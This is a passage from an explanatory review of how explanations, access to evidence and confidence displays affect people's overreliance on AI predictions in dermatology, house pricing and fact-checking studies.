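One way to limit the effort is to show a short rationale for routine cases and more evidence when a clinician's first diagnosis differs from the system's, as Xu and colleagues suggest. This focuses attention on cases where at least one of them is probably wrong, but it misses cases where both make the same mistake. Recording first diagnoses also lets a hospital measure overreliance in daily use.

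### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation is most likely to expose an error when checking it takes less work than doing the original task. For example, a user can check a quoted sentence against its source in seconds. A heat map over a mole offers no similar check, because the user still has to decide whether the highlighted area looks cancerous, which was the original task.

Xu and colleagues recommend showing the public similar images, since these encourage people to compare cases. But in their own experiment, similar images did slightly more harm than heat maps when the prediction was wrong. All the similar images had the same label as the prediction, so they could only seem to confirm it. Showing the closest examples of both melanoma and harmless moles would allow a fairer comparison, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

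Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested interval counterfactuals in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. An ordinary counterfactual might say that a house would pass a certain price if it had 120 square metres of floor space. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 115 to 135 square metres, which shows the user more of how the model behaves. In the study, 236 people estimated house prices after seeing a model's prediction, with one of three kinds of explanation or none.

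Only the group with interval counterfactuals made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. Feature importance scores and ordinary counterfactuals also seemed to help, but those results could be due to chance, and the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly. When participants later had to choose between the model's estimate and their own, those with interval counterfactuals chose the model's more often. This advantage disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

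Participants generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the model, so relying on it more was usually sensible. Röber and colleagues didn't test whether interval counterfactuals help people reject bad predictions, or measure how much effort these explanations save.

### Access to the evidence

A display can also show the material behind a prediction. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw a system's verdicts on eight factual claims and could open two source documents for each claim in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on the links provided to outside websites. The tasks differed, but the gap suggests that even a small effort discourages checking.

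The table shows how often participants used the system's verdict.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the system's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

All three groups used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more often than any other source of information. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many errors the documents prevented.

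Explanations also reduced checking. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Checking less saves time when the explanation summarises the evidence correctly, but it makes an error in the summary easier to miss. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, which is more than many clinicians could spend on an alert. For a patient's risk score, the evidence to check might be a graph of the original measurements, which a doctor can read much faster than two documents.

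### Showing uncertainty

Most classifiers already produce a number that a display can show as confidence. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones. The researchers had chosen the claims so that half the verdicts at each level were wrong, which means participants relied more on high-certainty verdicts even though these were no more likely to be correct.

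A confidence display helps only if the numbers are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of predictions with 80% confidence are correct. Developers should check calibration on data from their own patients or customers before showing the number. Even then, some confident predictions will be wrong. The lay people in the dermatology experiment who saw the prediction with its confidence still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the system made a mistake.

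Explaining the uncertainty in words didn't clearly work better than giving a number. The group that saw the written explanations used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest correct ones, and some participants found the text contradictory. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, tested a visual map of a classifier's uncertain cases with 196 people, measuring trust and satisfaction rather than decisions.

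A system can also withhold predictions that are too uncertain, as COMPOSER does when it labels a patient "indeterminate". Users then don't have to interpret a percentage, and they can't follow a wrong prediction that was withheld. But they also get no help with these cases, which may be the hardest ones for them too.
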